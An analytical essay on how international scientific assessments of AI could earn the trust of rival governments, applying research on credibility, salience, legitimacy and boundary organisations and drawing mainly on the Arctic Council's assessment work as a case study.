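# Designing international scientific assessments of AI that rival states can trust

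## What makes governments believe, use or reject a scientific assessment

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) need many of the same facts about it, such as what the most capable systems can do, how they fail and which safeguards work. Two governments can hardly agree on limits for a danger if one of them does not believe the danger exists. But each has good reason to distrust facts that the other helped to produce. A rival whose experts take part in an assessment can play down the risks of its own industry, or exaggerate risks whose remedy would slow everybody else.

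Shared facts usually come from a scientific assessment, an organised review of existing research that a group of experts writes to inform decisions. The Arctic Council, a forum of eight northern states including Russia and the United States, makes its assessments through six permanent expert bodies called working groups. AI has two main assessments. The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report) after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) in February 2026.

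None of these bodies can oblige a government to accept a finding. For a long time, the standard response to governments that ignored science was to produce better science. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) describes an extreme version of this model, in which scientists work in isolation from politics, their peers check the results, and someone then delivers a report to the people in charge. The paper argues that the model overrates credibility, meaning scientific believability, and neglects salience and legitimacy. People who study science advice now commonly use these three terms.

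### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

An assessment is credible to an audience if that audience judges its information scientifically sound. Most officials cannot check the science themselves, so they look at who took part, at the record of the organisation that produced it, and at whether the process seems to have let "interests" decide the results. Cash and colleagues give the example of the High Plains Aquifer, the body of groundwater that farmers across the central United States pump for irrigation. State officials trust their state geological survey's assessment of the aquifer because the survey employs the best geologists in the state and sends its work to peer review. Local landowners do not trust it, because those geologists do not know the conditions on their land.

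Information is salient if it bears on decisions its audience faces and arrives in time for them. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s lacked salience for its main intended readers, the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. They had little interest in the questions the assessors chose, and they largely ignored the result.

An assessment has legitimacy when its audience judges the process fair and attentive to their interests and views. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, participants from developing countries began to ask why so few scientists from their part of the world were involved and why the panel's work reflected so little of their perspective. People can raise these objections to the process and still accept the climate models.

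All three are judgements made by particular people, which is why Cash and colleagues call them "attributions". They insist that audiences apply different criteria. The US Congress, farmers in Zimbabwe and fishers in Nova Scotia, for example, will judge the same document differently. So whether an assessment is credible depends on who is judging it. People are also more likely to call information credible or fair when others already do.

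### Thresholds and trade-offs

The central claim of the 2002 paper by Cash and colleagues is that an assessment fails with an audience if that audience judges its credibility, salience or legitimacy too low, however high it rates the other two. Each audience has its own minimum for each of the three, so an assessment meant for two governments must meet six conditions.

Nobody knows where the thresholds for salience, credibility and legitimacy lie. Cash and colleagues say only that they exist, differ from issue to issue, and move over time. Their example is the US National Assessment of Climate Change, whose organisers first gathered regional groups to set the questions, then handed the work to a narrower set of experts. The first stage served salience and legitimacy, and the second served credibility.

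Staging the work like that is one way to deal with the problem that making an assessment seem more useful, scientifically credible or fair often makes it seem less so in another of these respects. If officials help to choose the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but readers may suspect that politics has influenced the science. Excluding officials reduces that suspicion, but the questions then drift towards whatever interests scientists. Widening the membership to make the process fairer can shift the subject away from what the original users needed to know. Plant breeders at the international maize and wheat centre in Mexico, for example, kept farmers out of their experiments so that the trials stayed standardised. The science was sound, but farmers had no say in the process, and the resulting crops did not suit local fields and lacked the taste and storage qualities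 that farmers wanted.

The Health Effects Institute, an American research body on air pollution from vehicles, had a similar drawback. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry, which did not trust each other's studies, paid for it in equal shares of about $3 million. Terry Keating, then at the EPA, describes its safeguards in the *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* by Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000). It had an independent board, one committee to choose the research and another to criticise it, and it published the critics' comments with the researchers' results. A 1993 National Academy of Sciences review found that its research was of high quality but not relevant or timely enough.

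A single step can also improve more than one of these judgements. Forecasters at a centre in the Pacific used data from local water managers to predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the ocean that disrupts rainfall. The managers found the forecasts more believable because they included data from their own streams and rain gauges, and fairer because they had helped produce them. Cash and colleagues admit that they have "yet to identify a successful formula" for balancing the three judgements. Their advice to an organiser amounts to monitoring all three in every audience and not letting any of them fall too low.

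### Boundary organisations

In the early 1980s, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn wrote about *boundary work*, the efforts people make to mark off science from what is not science. Research on who does this work, and how, starts from his idea, which grew out of a claim that many sociologists of science accept, that no fixed list of methods separates the two. Scientists draw the line, defend it against fraud and pseudo-science, and redraw it when circumstances change. An AI assessment requires many such decisions. For example, how often a safeguard fails in tests looks like a scientific question, and whether that rate is "unacceptable" looks like a political one, but whether it is "high" could be either, so someone on the drafting team has to decide how to treat it.

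The legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff later studied scientists who advise regulatory agencies and found that blurring the line between science and politics could lead to better policy than guarding it. At the workshop, the political scientist David Guston asked how much blurring helps and how much is destructive.

Guston answered with an idea from economics, the relation between a *principal* and an *agent*. *Principal–agent theory and research policy* (Braun and Guston, 2003) describes a principal as having money or authority but lacking the skill to do a job, and so handing it to an agent who has the skill. Because the agent knows things that the principal does not, the principal cannot easily tell beforehand which candidate is able (economists call this adverse selection) or afterwards whether the chosen one did its best (moral hazard). A government that commissions an assessment is in this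 position, because it lacks the expertise to do the work itself and so cannot fully check what the experts produce.

In Guston's account, a boundary organisation is an agent with two principals, one in politics and one in science, and it meets three conditions. First, it gives both sides a reason to make things that each can use for its own purposes, such as a model or a report, which sociologists call boundary objects. Second, people from both sides take part in it, along with professionals who mediate. Third, it answers to each side separately. The third condition matters most, because Guston argues that ties to both sides keep the organisation stable. Scientists can withdraw their cooperation and their good name if it leans towards politics, and politicians can withdraw the money if it leans towards science for its own sake.

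County agricultural agents on the Great Plains are a clear example. The state university employs them, but an elected county committee oversees their work and can recommend hiring or firing them. David Cash found that the agents could take farmers' questions to scientists and bring back results, partly because neither group could see them as working only for the other.

Their day-to-day work consists of four tasks. Making a groundwater model in southwest Nebraska, one of the cases in the 2002 paper, involved all four.

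- *Convening.* A county agent and the manager of the local water district brought together farmers, state water officials, federal geologists and university economists.
- *Translating.* They turned farmers' concerns into questions a model could answer, such as what a cap on pumping would do to the water level, and turned the output back into ordinary language.
- *Collaborating.* The participants built the model jointly. Federal scientists supplied the modelling, district technicians measured the local wells, and the users chose which policies to try out.
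- *Mediating.* The two go-betweens settled who decided what. Farmers had a say over the questions, while the scientists kept control of the methods and of peer review.

Cash and colleagues call the result of that last task a "selectively permeable" boundary, which allows outside influence on the questions but not on the results. Their list of what such bodies need also includes accountability to both sides and coordination of different kinds of expertise. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary*, a review for conservation scientists, lists nearly the same tasks.

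But Nebraska had a state university, an elected county committee and courts long before anyone worried about the aquifer. Clark Miller, a political scientist who worked on climate negotiations, thinks the theory relies too heavily on such institutions. In *Hybrid Management* (2001), he points out that the theory developed around American scientific and political institutions, which have long been stable. An agent can be tied to both sides only if each side has stable institutions.

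The case Miller presented at the workshop was the body that advises the UN climate convention on science and technology. The convention's text called for government representatives "competent in the relevant field of expertise" who would provide advice. In practice the delegates behaved more like a legislative subcommittee. They asked others for expert advice, judged it, and passed their judgement on to the full conference. They worked by consensus, so any country could tacitly hold up an issue. Much of their argument was about the boundary between science and politics. To count a country's greenhouse gas emissions, someone must decide what is worth measuring and how, and delegates had to settle whether that was a job for the IPCC, national governments or themselves. Guston describes such a body as a go-between that depends on two established powers, science and politics. Miller thinks it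 helps to decide what counts as science and what counts as politics, and can hold a good deal of power over both.

The objection does not refute Guston's account, and two-way accountability is still a sensible goal. But the designers of an international assessment cannot assume that the two sides, scientific and political, already exist as coherent groups. The UN AI Panel has no settled world community of AI scientists to answer to in the way that a county agent answers to a university, and its political side is a General Assembly of 193 states that disagree with one another.

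### When the political principals are rivals

Guston's basic account has a single political principal. Braun and Guston note that scholars have discussed agents with several principals less often, and that having several tends to favour the agent, presumably because no principal fully controls it. That advantage looks doubtful when an assessment serves governments hostile to each other. Each government watches for signs that the other has captured the agent, and can withdraw if it finds them. One government would see a long meeting between its officials and the lead authors as responsiveness, while the other would see it as evidence of capture.

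William Clark, who ran the Harvard project behind the workshop, said that each government would gladly settle a question on technical knowledge if the knowledge were its own, and that each knows the others feel the same way. His group had seen this in the UN negotiations on the ozone layer, where delegates presumed that scientific information reflected the political interests of the country that produced it. Clark calls such information "presumptively politicized science". Cash and colleagues had found that trust tends to spread, with one party's acceptance encouraging the next. Between rivals, though, one side's enthusiasm could plausibly make the other suspicious.

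Negotiators must also be able to defend the shared evidence at home, Clark noted, or their own citizens will see it as a sell-out. A minister may therefore find an assessment persuasive in private and still be unable to use it.

*Toward a general theory of boundary work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010) examines what rivalry changes by sorting cases according to how people use knowledge. When researchers only want to understand something, credibility is nearly all that matters. A single decision-maker, such as a farmer or a minister, also needs the knowledge to be relevant. When several users with conflicting aims want to bargain on the basis of the same knowledge, legitimacy becomes a separate requirement, because each user hopes to use the science to support its own side and suspects the others of trying the same. A party may then reject findings whose credibility and relevance it does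 not dispute, because it thinks someone chose the questions or evidence to put it at a disadvantage.

Clark and colleagues also sort cases by whether all users see the experts as one authoritative source, which they call "assessment", or as several sources that may conflict, which they call "political bargaining". An AI assessment could move from the first category to the second with no change to its text if readers in Beijing began to see its authors as a group of Americans and their allies, or if readers in Washington began counting how many were Chinese.

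Some organisations have answered to political rivals for years. Guston's example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which analysed technical questions for the US Congress. Democrats and Republicans both sat on its governing board and used its work, so it had to avoid favouring either party. It dealt with partisan differences within each study and produced reports that either side could use. Scholars attribute its reputation for neutrality to this accountability to both parties. A new Republican majority nevertheless closed the office in 1995, mainly to show that it was serious about cutting spending.

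The Health Effects Institute is a closer match for open hostility, since the EPA regulated the very companies that paid the other half of the bill. Both sponsors approved the appointments to its board, and after that the board ran the institute without them. And in the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a UN-backed study with more than 1,300 experts, the chapter on tropical forests had to satisfy both conservationists and advocates of economic development. Its organisers sent the work through two separate governing bodies, the steering group of their own research programme and the board of the wider assessment, on which conservation and development organisations both had seats. Major parties on all sides accepted the result, according to Clark and colleagues. (Two of the seven authors worked at the agroforestry centre that took part in the programme, and the programme gave the study institutional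 support, so theirs is partly an insiders' verdict.)

The two American bodies had an authority above the disputing parties, which an assessment between rival states lacks. Congress pushed carmakers and the EPA to work together when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 and required the industry to prove its products safe, and Democrats and Republicans share a legislature. No similar authority can bring two governments back together after one has left an assessment, and Miller's point about missing foundations applies most strongly here.

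Suppose two rival governments, A and B, each score an AI assessment out of 10 for credibility, salience and legitimacy, and each rejects it if any score is below 6. The organisers can choose among three designs.

| Design (invented figures) | A: credibility, salience, legitimacy | B: credibility, salience, legitimacy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write the text with no state review | 8, 7, 7 | 7, 6, 4 | B rejects |
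| States approve the text line by line | 5, 7, 7 | 6, 7, 8 | A rejects |
| Independent authors write it, with a right to recorded dissent | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 6, 6 | Both accept |

With no state review, B gives the science a 7 but rejects the report because it had no part in a process that it thinks its rival's experts dominate. Line-by-line approval removes that objection and raises B's score for legitimacy from 4 to 8. But A now suspects that diplomats have bargained over the findings, and its score for credibility drops from 8 to 5. In the last design, the authors keep control of the text, and anyone who disagrees can say so in print. A's score for credibility is then 7, B's score for legitimacy is 6, and no score is below 6.

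The six scores add up to 39 in the first design and to 40 in each of the other two. An organiser who chose by average score would therefore rate line-by-line approval and recorded dissent equally, although only recorded dissent works. Under a threshold rule, the lowest of the six scores matters most, and it rises from 4 in the first design to 5 with line-by-line approval and 6 with recorded dissent.

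The success is also fragile. Two of B's scores are exactly at the threshold, so even a brief worsening of relations between the two governments could undo it. If the threshold were 7 instead of 6, none of the three designs would satisfy both governments. The figures only illustrate how the rule works and are not evidence that recorded dissent would have this effect on real governments.

### How well the theory has held up

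Most of the support for the theory comes from case studies. For the 2002 paper, Cash and colleagues reviewed earlier research, held workshops with scientists and officials on several continents, and compared cases in four areas: water management on the Great Plains, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, international crop research, and North Atlantic fisheries. The comparisons within an area are the most useful. Nebraska's water districts had go-betweens and got usable models. Several districts in Texas lacked close ties to university and federal scientists, and by the late 1990s they wanted to limit pumping but had no analysis that would persuade their own voters. The Pacific islands had a forecasting centre that linked modellers with users. Southern Africa had nothing equivalent, and forecasts reached its farmers late or in a form they could not interpret. These contrasts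 fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. Cash and colleagues mention, for example, that southern African farmers may also have lacked the means to act on a forecast.

The water study was the most thorough of the four. Guston and colleagues record that Cash interviewed more than 80 scientists, managers, extension agents and farmers, surveyed 220 county agents, and drew on data from nine counties in Nebraska, Kansas and Texas. A later article by Cash's group, from 2003, rested on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. But Clark and colleagues, several of whom had helped to build the theory, acknowledged that most of the cases concerned a single local or national effort, in fairly simple situations, in a few countries of Europe and North America. They tried to correct this with their own study of forest programmes in the tropics.

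*Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge* (Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts, 2016) was the first statistical test. It compared studies that changed policy with those that did not, in research on the benefits people draw from nature, such as clean water and protection from storms. It covered 15 cases from around the world, using surveys of decision-makers and expert reviews of how much each study had affected policy. Impact was associated with legitimacy more often than with credibility or salience. The University of Vermont, where two of the three authors worked, summarised the study as showing that engagement with the people affected, through meetings, calls and emails, predicted impact better than perceived scientific credibility.

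This finding is encouraging for anyone designing an assessment for rivals, but it is easy to overstate. All 15 cases used the same standardised software for the scientific part. This was a sensible way to hold the quality of the science steady, but if credibility hardly varied between cases, it had little chance of predicting outcomes. The finding could mean that legitimacy matters more than credibility, or equally that legitimacy decides the outcome once everyone's science is good enough, as a threshold theory would predict. Fifteen cases are also few for separating the effects of three judgements that often rise and fall together. Causation may also run the other way, because an official who has acted on a study has a motive to remember the process as fair. Finally, the decisions concerned matters such as coastal protection and endangered species, which are very different from a contest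 between great powers.

Whether governments use an assessment also depends on what counts as use. *Institutional challenges in putting ecosystem service knowledge* (2017) covers 22 cases of land and water management in Europe and Latin America. The knowledge never served as an impartial basis for choosing between policy options. In most cases, working closely with the researchers somewhat changed how people thought about the problem, but competing interests and political agendas held back more direct use. These settings were much friendlier than a dispute between rival states, which gives governments reason to doubt that an AI assessment would settle one.

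The terms credibility, relevance and legitimacy have drawn complaints from the start, including from their inventors. At the 1999 workshop, William Clark asked for better definitions and "more analytic clarity", which the later definitions did not fully provide. According to the 2002 paper, people judge credibility by proxies, including who took part and whether interests shaped the process. Legitimacy also depends on who took part, and on how the work was done, so officials who answered separate survey questions about credibility and legitimacy might well be rating the same thing twice.

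The collapse of the northern cod stock off Newfoundland shows how hard it is to classify a real complaint as one about credibility or legitimacy. Government scientists had estimated the stock using catch figures from the large offshore boats. Inshore fishermen were catching less and less, but the calculation did not include their observations. They said the estimates were wrong, which is a complaint about credibility. Cash and colleagues classify the main grievance as one of legitimacy, because the process had considered evidence from only one fleet. Both readings seem right, and the definitions do not settle which one applies. The framework's terms also vary between studies. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, a study of how the design of expert committees affects their advice, presents the framework as quality, relevance and legitimacy. Advice might have quality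 whether or not anyone recognises it, whereas credibility in the original sense exists only if an audience perceives it.

Another worry is that the theory rules out too little. The 2002 paper has a table showing how an attempt to raise each of the three judgements affects the other two, and all six entries allow for both a rise and a fall. This is probably true to life, but it means the theory cannot predict whether adding government reviewers to an assessment will help or hurt it with a particular audience. Clark and colleagues later used favourable judgements of credibility, salience and legitimacy as their measure of whether boundary work had succeeded, so their study cannot also test whether those judgements lead governments to act.

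Rival governments also have reasons to misreport their judgements. Cash and colleagues note that people who dislike what an assessment implies will play up its uncertainties to attack its credibility. Complaints about unfair process can be used in the same way. A government that says it rejects an assessment because its authors were biased may believe this, or it may have disliked the conclusions and looked for a respectable reason. To tell which, one would have to know how the same government treated an equally well-run assessment whose conclusions suited it, and the four case areas of the 2002 paper contain no such pair of assessments.

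## How the Arctic Council's working groups made their assessments

Between 1996 and 2021, Russian and American scientists and officials assessed the Arctic environment together through the Arctic Council's working groups. The arrangement grew out of the last years of the Cold War. In October 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed making the Arctic a "zone of peace", but Western governments hesitated (Fenge, *The Arctic Council*, 2013). Concern about pollution did more to bring the two sides together. Emissions from industrial plants on Russia's Kola Peninsula were reaching northern Finland, and the Soviet Union admitted dumping radioactive material in the Kara and White seas. Finland approached the other Arctic governments in 1989, and in 1991 all eight adopted an environmental protection strategy. Under it they created the Arctic Monitoring and Assessment Programme (AMAP), which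 assesses pollution and climate change. The Council took over AMAP and the strategy's other programmes in 1996.

### Members, rules and the ban on military matters

In 1996, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States signed a declaration in Ottawa that established the Arctic Council as a "high level forum" with no legal power over its members. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Ministers meet every two years, and diplomats called Senior Arctic Officials direct the working groups between meetings. Besides AMAP, there are working groups for wildlife, the marine environment, emergencies, sustainable development and the clean-up of pollution sources.

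Six Indigenous peoples' organisations, the Permanent Participants, take part in the Council alongside the states. They can speak on the same terms as the states, which are supposed to consult them fully, but they have no vote, and under the declaration they must always be fewer than the states. In practice they have more power than these rules suggest. *The Arctic as a boundary object* (Hansen-Magnusson and Gehrke, 2025) credits them with the rare ability to veto, in effect, state projects. Observers have less say. By 2013 they included twelve non-Arctic states, among them China, India and Japan, which could send experts to the working groups but took no part in decisions.

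The Council has no regular budget for assessments. A state that wants a project usually has to lead it, pay for it or find others who will. After ministers approved an assessment of Arctic biodiversity in 2006, members took more than two years to offer enough money and staff to start it.

The United States had joined reluctantly and wanted detailed rules to ensure that the Council did only what its members had authorised. European members preferred a short set of rules. According to Fenge, the negotiations took more than 18 months and produced 47 clauses. Ministers must approve every project, and officials from every member state must clear material before the Council publishes it.

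A footnote to the declaration states that the Arctic Council "should not deal with matters related to military security". This exclusion allowed scientists and diplomats to go on meeting about mercury or sea ice while their governments quarrelled about other things. Ulmer and Clement, in *The Arctic Council as a Model for Regional Collaboration*, credit it with keeping the work going through Russia's invasions of Georgia and Crimea. Fran Ulmer saw much of this up close, having chaired the US Arctic Research Commission for nearly a decade.

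The footnote also excluded military matters that some of the Council's earliest supporters had wanted it to discuss. Peace and security were among the main concerns of the Canadian arms-control, conservation and Inuit groups that campaigned for a council around 1990. AMAP could still study radioactivity as a pollutant, and has an expert group for it, but the Council could not discuss the fleets and weapons in the same waters. The Council could therefore keep military disputes out of its work, but it had no procedure for one that its members could not ignore.

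### An AMAP assessment from start to finish

AMAP's (2015) rules for experts and reviewers applied in the last years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The AMAP (2025) guidelines describe the whole process in more detail and let each assessment adapt it.

An assessment usually starts when AMAP's heads of delegation, who represent the eight states and the six Permanent Participants, decide to do one. Ministers or Senior Arctic Officials may have asked for it, or AMAP's experts may have persuaded the delegations that it was due. The heads of delegation then work out with the lead experts which "policy-relevant science questions" the assessment should answer, and endorse an outline and a timetable.

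Governments can change a good deal at the outline stage. In October 2003 AMAP presented an outline for an assessment of oil and gas in the Arctic. The Senior Arctic Officials found it mostly acceptable but sent it back because they wanted it to cover the benefits of oil and gas as well as the risks, according to the draft minutes of the Arctic Council's *Meeting of Senior Arctic Officials* (2004), whose heading gives the wrong year. One can see the request as a fair correction to a study of contamination or as producers protecting an industry. Either way, the officials asked for a change to the assessment's questions before anyone had written its findings.

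The choice of experts is more open. States, Permanent Participants, observers and members of the expert groups can nominate people. AMAP's secretariat in Norway and the leaders of the relevant expert group then choose among them based on expertise and the balance of countries and of men and women. AMAP drew on about 200 experts for an assessment of snow, water, ice and permafrost that used results from the International Polar Year of 2007–2009. Experts are supposed to give their own views, not their government's. But whoever nominates a core member also has to find the money for that person's time and travel, so a government can weaken its country's part in the science by not paying.

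AMAP's *Monitoring and Assessment* explains that the programme relies as far as possible on monitoring that countries and international bodies already do, and tries to make the results comparable. National data managers check their country's figures and send them to shared data centres. Authors can grade measurements from A to D by how well the collectors documented their quality control. They may use A and B data to establish trends over time or between places, but C data only for relative trends, and they should leave out D data.

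Chapter authors then draft the technical report, and each country's head of delegation sends the drafts to agencies and experts at home, who check for missing or misread national data. The 2025 guidelines divide this into an early data check and a later internal review, and stress that the review is not national "censoring". Independent scientists also review the text, ideally two or three for each major section. They are unpaid, and they remain anonymous unless they choose otherwise. The authors record how they dealt with each comment, and AMAP can release that record.

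The heads of delegation negotiate the summary for policymakers, the short version for governments, but do not approve the technical report. A science writer normally drafts the summary with the lead authors. Once the delegations have agreed on the wording, the lead authors must confirm that it matches the report and has no errors or important omissions.

| Text | Who drafts it | Who has the final say |
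|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Expert authors | The authors |
| Summary for policymakers | A science writer, with the lead authors | Heads of delegation, by consensus |
| Ministers' declaration | Senior Arctic Officials, with input from Permanent Participants | Ministers, by consensus |

This is close to the "selectively permeable" boundary of the Nebraska groundwater model, except that AMAP's governments also control the summary at the end. A government that dislikes a finding can hold up the summary or press for softer wording, but the finding stays in the technical report, where any reader can compare it with the summary.

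AMAP has usually timed its assessments for the ministers' meeting, which is held every two years. Ministers may welcome the findings, endorse recommendations or ask for further work, but governments do not have to act on any of it.

### The Arctic Climate Impact Assessment

In 2003 and 2004 the Arctic Council's members fought over how much control their diplomats should have over what the Council published about climate change. Ministers meeting at Barrow, Alaska, in October 2000 had commissioned the Arctic Climate Impact Assessment from the Arctic Monitoring and Assessment Programme (AMAP), the wildlife working group and an international committee of Arctic scientists. More than 300 researchers, Indigenous representatives and other experts from 15 countries wrote it, and over 160 independent scientists and experts reviewed it, according to the Council's *Arctic Climate Impact Assessment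 Policy Document* (2004). The United States led the work and paid for most of it. The overview is 120 pages long and the full report 1,000, according to the US National Science Foundation.

The Permanent Participants persuaded ministers to include health and culture, which the global climate assessments of the time did not consider, and they contributed traditional knowledge. They also wrote a joint statement for the front of the science volumes, urging Arctic states to cut their emissions, but it was judged too political to go in.

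The overview listed ten key findings, including that the Arctic was already warming rapidly and that much larger changes were coming, with consequences for the rest of the world. Less sea ice would probably increase shipping and make resources easier to reach, while storms would threaten coastal towns and thawing ground would damage roads and buildings. According to the overview, polar bears, walrus and ice-living seals were very likely to decline, some of them to the point of extinction, and warming might destroy the Inuit's hunting and food-sharing culture.

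In 2000 ministers approved a work plan for three documents: a full science report, an overview and a policy report. During 2003 a team from the states and the Permanent Participants drafted the policy report, with recommendations on cutting emissions, adapting to warming, research and education. At the team's third meeting, that autumn, the American delegate presented an undated, unsigned one-page statement calling for governments to consider the finished science before anyone developed recommendations. This account comes mainly from the Inuit Circumpolar Conference's *Climate Change*, which quotes the statement and several letters at length. The Conference is a Permanent Participant and was the leading opponent of the American position.

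The American argument was reasonable in itself, since recommendations should follow from findings and the findings were still in draft, but it contradicted the plan ministers had approved three years earlier. The ministers were due to receive the assessment in October 2004, during a US presidential campaign. The president of the Conference's Alaskan branch warned the US official that people would think Washington wanted to delay the document until after the vote. The Council later moved the ministers' meeting to late November. The draft minutes of October 2003 record only "ongoing consultations" about the timetable.

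Senior Arctic Officials then took over the drafting. In January 2004 their chair wrote that they had not yet decided whether to call the result recommendations "or something else". By August they had a draft with no recommendations, written in the style of a ministers' declaration. The United States maintained that a separate policy report needed consensus among the officials, and withheld its consent. The Conference replied that ministers had already ordered the report and that officials could not overrule them.

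The Conference's chair, Sheila Watt-Cloutier, took the dispute to a US Senate committee on 15 September 2004. (Fenge dates her testimony to 2003, but the sequence of letters fits 2004.) She accused the State Department of undermining an assessment that the United States had largely paid for. Three senators, including John McCain, wrote to the secretary of state, and newspapers and radio stations across the country covered the story.

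When ministers met in Reykjavik on 24 November 2004, both sides got part of what they wanted. The Council issued a separate policy document with recommendations, but its text came from the ministers' declaration and the Senior Arctic Officials' report, which diplomats had negotiated. It calls for "timely, measured and concerted action" on global emissions but sets no targets or dates. Fenge writes that people at the time still saw the language on emissions as something of a breakthrough. SpaceDaily reported that Iceland's environment minister told reporters ministers had not come to "recommend or dictate the actions of individual governments", although the document is full of recommendations to member states.

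Neither Fenge nor the Conference describes any American attempt to change the scientific findings. The dispute was over what governments should say about them, when, and in what kind of document. This suggests that separating the technical report from the policy text worked, but the administration may also have found the science awkward to attack because it had paid for most of the work and its own researchers had led it.

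The publicity saved the recommendations, but it also seems to have somewhat reduced the working groups' independence. Until 2003, once ministers had approved a project, Senior Arctic Officials mostly left the groups to draw their own conclusions and report directly to ministers. Some in the Council felt the climate assessment's policy process had got "out of control". Afterwards the officials supervised assessments and recommendations more closely, and took over from the working groups in representing the Council publicly.

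### From Arctic mercury to a global treaty

AMAP's work has also influenced law far outside the Arctic. Winds, rivers and ocean currents bring most of the Arctic's mercury from elsewhere, so Arctic governments could not solve the problem by cutting their own emissions. Mercury's concentration typically increases two- to sevenfold with each step up the food chain, so Indigenous people who live by hunting and fishing are especially exposed.

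Platjouw, Steindal and Borch (2018), in *From Arctic Science to International Law*, trace how this evidence reached the negotiators of the Minamata Convention, the global treaty on mercury. In its first assessment, published in short form in 1997 and in full in 1998, AMAP included a chapter on heavy metals and recommended that Arctic states reduce their own emissions, complete a regional agreement on heavy metals and explore "other legal mechanisms". Platjouw and colleagues suggest that this last phrase may be an early trace of the later treaty, though they offer this only as one possible reading. In its second assessment, in 2002, AMAP was more direct, calling for regional and global action on mercury and asking that any proposals from the UN Environment Programme take account of the Arctic.

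The Arctic Monitoring and Assessment Programme (AMAP) went from supplying Arctic data to coordinating mercury research and presenting it to governments. Some scientists had links to both AMAP and national delegations, and influenced the negotiations and final text of the Minamata Convention on Mercury. Governments adopted the convention in October 2013, and it took effect in August 2017. It bans new mercury mines, phases out existing ones and restricts mercury in many products.

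Platjouw and colleagues write that research on harm in the Arctic was the main force behind the initiative for a treaty, and that AMAP's knowledge was an important driver of it. A history of one treaty cannot show whether governments would have agreed to it without AMAP. Platjouw and colleagues doubt how much the convention will achieve, because it leaves countries considerable freedom over their emissions.

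There is similar evidence from the earlier global treaty on persistent organic pollutants, which are long-lasting chemicals such as some pesticides and PCBs. Fenge says AMAP's first assessments influenced both that treaty, the Stockholm Convention of 2001, and a regional protocol of 1998. Those agreements specifically mention the Arctic and its Indigenous inhabitants, which no international law had done before. But he adds that nobody had yet examined in detail what governments did after the Council's assessments. Platjouw and colleagues could not establish whether the member states had agreed on a strategy of influencing global treaties or AMAP's secretariat had largely pursued it alone.

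In 1998, ministers had urged early ratification of the Stockholm treaty while negotiators were still working on it. The United States signed it in 2001 but had not ratified it when the University of Washington's *Arctic Council still visionary leader* appeared. So a member could help produce AMAP's evidence and accept it without accepting the legal obligations that followed. Rivals could also agree on these findings easily because much of the pollution came from outside the Arctic, and no member had to accuse another of causing it.

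### Russian data and the annexation of Crimea

Russia had been central to the cooperation from the start, because a main purpose of the 1991 strategy was to help the Soviet Union clean up its northern environment. Russia later had the same power to block decisions as the other members, chaired the Council from 2004 to 2006 and nominated experts and officers for the working groups. The Russian Association of Indigenous Peoples of the North was a Permanent Participant. Many delegates came to cite a project to make production cleaner at Norilsk, the Siberian nickel centre, as a model.

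The same draft minutes of October 2003 also show weaknesses in Russian participation, at a time when relations were fairly good. The working group on pollution sources was unsure what Russia would contribute to its project on PCBs, and the chair and the Netherlands called for more active Russian involvement. The Russian delegate promised support. Russia also asked AMAP to include the state of Russia's major rivers in the plan for 2004–2010 because they affect the Arctic climate. This suggests that existing work did not cover the rivers well enough.

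These signs point to uneven cooperation, but they don't show how many measurements were missing. Still, AMAP built on national monitoring, so it had few other sources wherever Russian agencies measured little or did not share their results. The Swedish Research Council's *Political cooperation made the Arctic a wake-up call* (2007) reports that Annika Nilsson's dissertation on the climate assessment connected growing knowledge about the Arctic with growing political cooperation. As countries coordinated their observations, the picture of the whole region became more complete, but this dependence on cooperation also meant that a political break could damage the science.

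Hansen-Magnusson and Gehrke note that the Arctic Council continued to function after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and that Russia and the United States kept cooperating in the Council while they confronted each other at the UN. The dissertation *State Learning and Role Playing* examines two sets of Council talks that ran from 2013 to 2015, spanning the annexation. One was on preventing oil spills and the other on reducing short-lived climate pollutants. AMAP had five assessments ready for the ministers' meeting in Alaska in May 2017, including a new one on snow, water, ice and permafrost, according to UArctic's *5 new AMAP assessments published*.

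The military-security footnote probably helped, because it gave every government a respectable reason to keep taking part. Supporters of the Council often give it all the credit, but it was still in force in March 2022, when the seven members other than Russia stopped taking part. Their willingness to cooperate must have depended at least partly on what Russia had done and how much of it they were willing to overlook.

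### The Council as a boundary organisation

Jennifer Spence interviewed 60 people involved in the Arctic Council and other Arctic institutions between September 2014 and March 2015, when Russia's annexation of Crimea was still recent. *Is a Melting Arctic Making the Arctic Council Too Cool* (Spence, 2017) treats the Council as a boundary organisation and attributes much of its success to high-quality products, such as the climate assessment, that both scientists and policymakers could use.

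Her Arctic evidence complicates the three judgements of credibility, salience and legitimacy. To find an assessment credible, people looked for Indigenous knowledge and, in some cases, the views of business, as well as scientific quality. Salience did not always begin with officials' needs. Governments showed little interest in the Council when they founded it, and many recognised its relevance only after the climate assessment made news around the world. On legitimacy, many interviewees pointed to the Permanent Participants, whose presence gave the Council a moral authority that few bodies of states have.

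As the Council's reputation grew, it faced pressure to act as well as to inform, and Spence concludes that this pressure was compromising its effectiveness as a boundary organisation. Only states can make binding commitments, so scientists and Indigenous representatives had much less to contribute to negotiations on the search and rescue agreement, signed in 2011, than to an assessment. Work on black carbon, the soot that speeds up melting, began with scientific and Indigenous concerns, but government officials allowed little negotiation over substance once commitments were at stake.

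Ulmer and Clement see the same agreements as a success, because the Council's shipping assessment helped bring about the first two. Both views can be right, since an assessment that leads to a treaty has succeeded, but the next one may be harder to write if governments expect it to lead to obligations too. Spence's evidence is limited because most of her interviewees were insiders and the Council is a single case. She also widened the definitions of the three judgements to fit what she found, which makes it harder for any case to count against the theory.

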